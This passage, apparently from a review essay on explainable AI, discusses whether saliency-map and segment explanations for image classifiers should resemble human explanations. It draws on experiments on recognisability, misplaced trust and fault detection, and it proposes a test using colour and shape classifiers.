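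These experiments show which segments are easy to recognise, but not which make good explanations. Müller and colleagues say they cannot judge whether the maps are useful, because they had no comparison condition without explanations. A segment can also be hard to recognise because it accurately shows what the network uses. If a network identifies dining rooms by their windows, a faithful map should show a window. People will find that segment uninformative about the scene, even though it reveals something important about the network.

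### Should an AI's explanation resemble a human one?

The argument for humanlike explanations is that people can understand a familiar explanation, check it against what they know and correct the system if it is wrong. The segment experiments support the claim about understanding, because people recognised an image more reliably from the parts that other people had chosen. *HIVE* offers weaker support. ProtoTree's scores for how alike image parts look were almost unrelated to people's judgements (a correlation of 0.06), and people picked the right bird from its explanations only 33.8% of the time. The mismatch may not be the reason for this low accuracy, because ProtoTree's explanations were also more complicated than a heat map, and Kim and colleagues had to simplify them heavily.

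Humanlike explanations can, however, make it harder to check a network for faults. People detected the husky network's fault because its maps marked the background, which is not where a person would look to identify a dog. Maps adjusted to resemble human attention would have marked the animal and hidden the fault. The same risk applies to any method that trains saliency maps to match people's gaze, unless the network itself changes too. There is less evidence on whether explanations help people correct faults. The developers in Müller's review used saliency maps to find faults, but it was not always clear what they should do about them.

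One argument against making explanations resemble human ones is that a familiar explanation can lead people to trust a wrong answer. Several studies in the review suggest this happens. When a map marked sensible areas, people tended to infer that the AI was right, and in one study well-placed maps made people agree with the AI whether or not it was right. Another study suggested that easily understood maps make people more likely to repeat the AI's mistakes. However, Kim and colleagues found almost no relationship between how well a heat map covered the object and how confident people were in the answer. Badly placed maps also did surprisingly little harm in most of the studies that tested them. The risk is therefore real but probably varies, and it may depend on whether people can judge the answer without the map.

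The other objection is that an unfamiliar strategy may be valid. With the leaves, for example, the network had found differences that laypeople did not know about, and its maps helped them predict its answers. Müller and colleagues also describe a 2019 study by Zhang and colleagues in which people recognised scenes from fewer segments when an XAI method had chosen them than when other people had. The human choosers had concentrated on the main object and left out its informative surroundings, so human choices are not always the best guide even to what people need. In Müller and colleagues' own study, however, people needed fewer segments on average when humans had chosen them. This may be because those segments included more of the surroundings.

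Separating the terms of an explanation from the reason it gives resolves much of this dispute. "Because it is red" uses words that everyone understands to report a reason that most people would not have given. It is easy to understand and check, and it does not make the colour classifier look more sensible than it is. The experiments support explanations of this kind. In the studies Müller reviewed, explanations that added information about what the AI had perceived in the marked areas, for example by showing similar images, always helped more than a standard saliency map. Humanlike terms seem a reasonable goal, but a humanlike reason is appropriate only if the system really has one.

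A controlled visual task could test whether humanlike explanations help the people who receive them. Colin and colleagues describe a study that used computer-generated images to find out whether people could identify the features that had biased a model. None of the explanations it tested helped more than having no explanation. To test the effect of resembling a human explanation, researchers could train one classifier to sort by colour and another by shape, and give some people the explanation "red" and others "round" for each. They could then ask people to rate the explanation, predict how the classifier would sort blue circles, and decide when to accept its answers. If people rated "round" higher for both classifiers but it led them to accept the colour classifier's mistakes, the harm would clearly come from giving a humanlike reason that was false.
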